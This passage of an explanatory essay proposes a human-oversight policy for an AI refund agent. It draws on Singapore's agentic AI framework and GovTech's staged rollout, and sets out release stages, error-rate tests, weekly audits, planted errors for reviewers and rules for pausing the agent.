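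Singapore's voluntary guidance is the closest of the three to an oversight policy. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It aims to "make humans meaningfully accountable" but accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It therefore recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If no supervisor is available, the default should be to deny the action.

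It is hard to decide what counts as a checkpoint. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. If the refund desk took that literally, a clerk would have to approve all 1,000 cases, which is the kind of oversight IMDA considers impractical. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA suggests requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more workable.

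IMDA also advises companies to audit their reviewers. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Both are easy to record, but neither measures how many errors reviewers catch. Companies could measure that by planting errors for reviewers to find.

All of this guidance comes from organisations that want companies to adopt AI. It gives workers a limited part in setting the rules. In IMDA's sample division of responsibilities, leaders decide what agents may do, while the staff who use them attend training, follow the policy and report faults. IMDA does suggest letting users set stricter approval limits for themselves.

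In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of British unions, published a draft bill that would require employers to consult workers before using AI to make high-risk decisions about them. It would also give workers the right to have a human reconsider those decisions.

The bill covers decisions that affect workers, so it would not normally apply to a refund agent. But it makes sense to consult the clerks too, because they know how long a proper check takes and are likely to be blamed when one fails. Many also have no choice about using AI. In a Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires it.

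Clerks have an interest in keeping review work and the shop has an interest in cutting it, so measured error rates are a better basis than negotiation for deciding which refunds need review. Clerks should still have a say in how many cases one person reviews in a day, what happens when they miss an error and whether managers may use test results to judge them.

### Releasing the refund agent in stages

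The shop first needs to know how often its agent is wrong. IMDA recommends a gradual release that limits who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, followed this approach with coding agents. In October 2025 it let only its own employees use them, only for low-risk systems, and blocked a common way of connecting them to outside tools. Meanwhile it prepared central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks. It then began extending access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

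GovTech used the first phase to fix practical problems, including the burden of constant approval requests. Its account gives no maximum error rate that the agents had to meet before the second phase. Without such a test, a company may give an agent more powers simply because the planned date has arrived.

The refund desk could use four stages:

1. Clerks decide every refund as before, while the agent records what it would have done. A second clerk settles each disagreement.
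2. The agent prepares every case, and a clerk reviews it before it takes effect.
3. The agent settles straightforward refunds of up to $50 alone.
4. The limit rises to $200.

Stage 1 adds little work, because the clerks already handle the requests, but it can't reveal errors that the clerk and the agent both make. Before stages 3 and 4, the shop randomly picks 300 cases from the group it is about to release, and clerks rework them without seeing the agent's answers. The agent passes if no more than three of its answers are wrong. The shop can then be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate for that group is below 2.6%, which is under the clerk's break-even point of 3.2%.

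Three errors in 300 is 1%, the error rate that corresponds to a $200 review limit in the earlier table. The test is strict enough that an agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about 15% of the time. An agent with a rate of 1% would pass about 65% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% about 93%. If the agent fails, the shop should improve it or keep the lower limit rather than repeat the test until the agent passes by chance.

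### An oversight policy for the refund desk

Once the agent reaches stage 4, the policy could divide requests like this:

| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Up to $200, with matching records and adequate confidence | The agent alone |
| Over $200, conflicting records or low confidence | A clerk reviews the agent's work before it takes effect |
| Over $2,000, suspected fraud, an injury or a legal threat | A clerk decides before seeing the agent's recommendation |
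| More than the customer paid, or to a different account | The payment system blocks it |

The shop sets the confidence cut-off so that clerks see about 100 requests a week in total. The rest of the policy covers responsibility, checks and emergencies:

- The refund manager owns the policy and decides any case that the rules don't cover. The manager and a named deputy can each pause the agent immediately.
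- Reviewers see the customer's message, the order history, the rule the agent applied and its confidence. They can approve, correct or reject the result.
- The shop may not punish a clerk for overruling the agent in good faith. It judges a missed error by what the clerk could realistically have noticed.
- If nobody reviews a case within two working days, it goes to the manager. The agent never pays it by default.
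- Every refusal tells the customer how to reach a clerk who can reverse it.
- Each week, clerks rework 50 random refunds that the agent settled alone, without seeing its answers first. A disagreement counts as an error only after a second clerk has confirmed it.
- Each week, the manager adds five wrong refunds to the review queue, marked so that the payment system can't pay them. Clerks know that this happens. The manager uses the results to improve the review process and doesn't rank clerks by them.
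- The system logs the records the agent opened, its actions, the reviewer's changes and the versions of the model, prompt and refund rules. Neither the agent nor the clerks can edit the log.
- The payment system pauses the agent if it pays out more than one and a half times a normal day's total.
- Full review returns if the weekly audit finds three or more errors. It also returns for any group of refunds affected by a new model, prompt or refund rule. In both cases it lasts until the agent passes the 300-case test again.
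- Every three months, the manager and the clerks go through the results together and agree any changes to workloads and procedures.

An agent with a 1% error rate would trigger full review by chance in about one week in 72. If its error rate jumped to 10%, the audit would have an 89% chance of detecting the change in the first week. If it rose to 5%, the chance would be 46% each week. The audit therefore works best against large, sudden failures, so the manager should also add up several weeks' results to look for a slow decline.

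If clerks miss more planted errors over about ten weeks, sending the same clerks more refunds would probably make matters worse. The manager should instead start by reducing the number of cases each clerk sees, improving the information on the screen or arranging more training.

If the agent gets 1% of cases wrong, the desk starts with 10 errors a week. Suppose the 100 cases selected for review contain six of those errors, and the clerks, as before, correct 60% of the errors they review and spoil 2% of the correct cases. About eight errors would then remain, compared with about 24 under full review. Selective review barely reduces the number of errors, but it focuses the clerks' effort on the expensive ones.

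Routine work under the policy would take about eight and a half hours a week: a little over three for the selected cases, five for the audit and a few minutes for the planted errors. Appeals and disagreements would add to that. Checking all 1,000 refunds for two minutes each would take 33 hours. Because the clerks rework the audited cases by hand, the audit also gives them the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

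If the shop keeps only one part-time clerk because the workload is low, it will not have enough staff to restore full review, which takes at least 33 hours a week, or to process refunds without the agent, which takes 100. IMDA warns that companies may have nobody who can carry out a critical process by hand when an agent fails. The shop could train staff from other departments and have each rework a few audit files every month. It could also decide in advance which refunds to handle first if the agent fails, since even trained staff may not be able to process 1,000 requests in a week.
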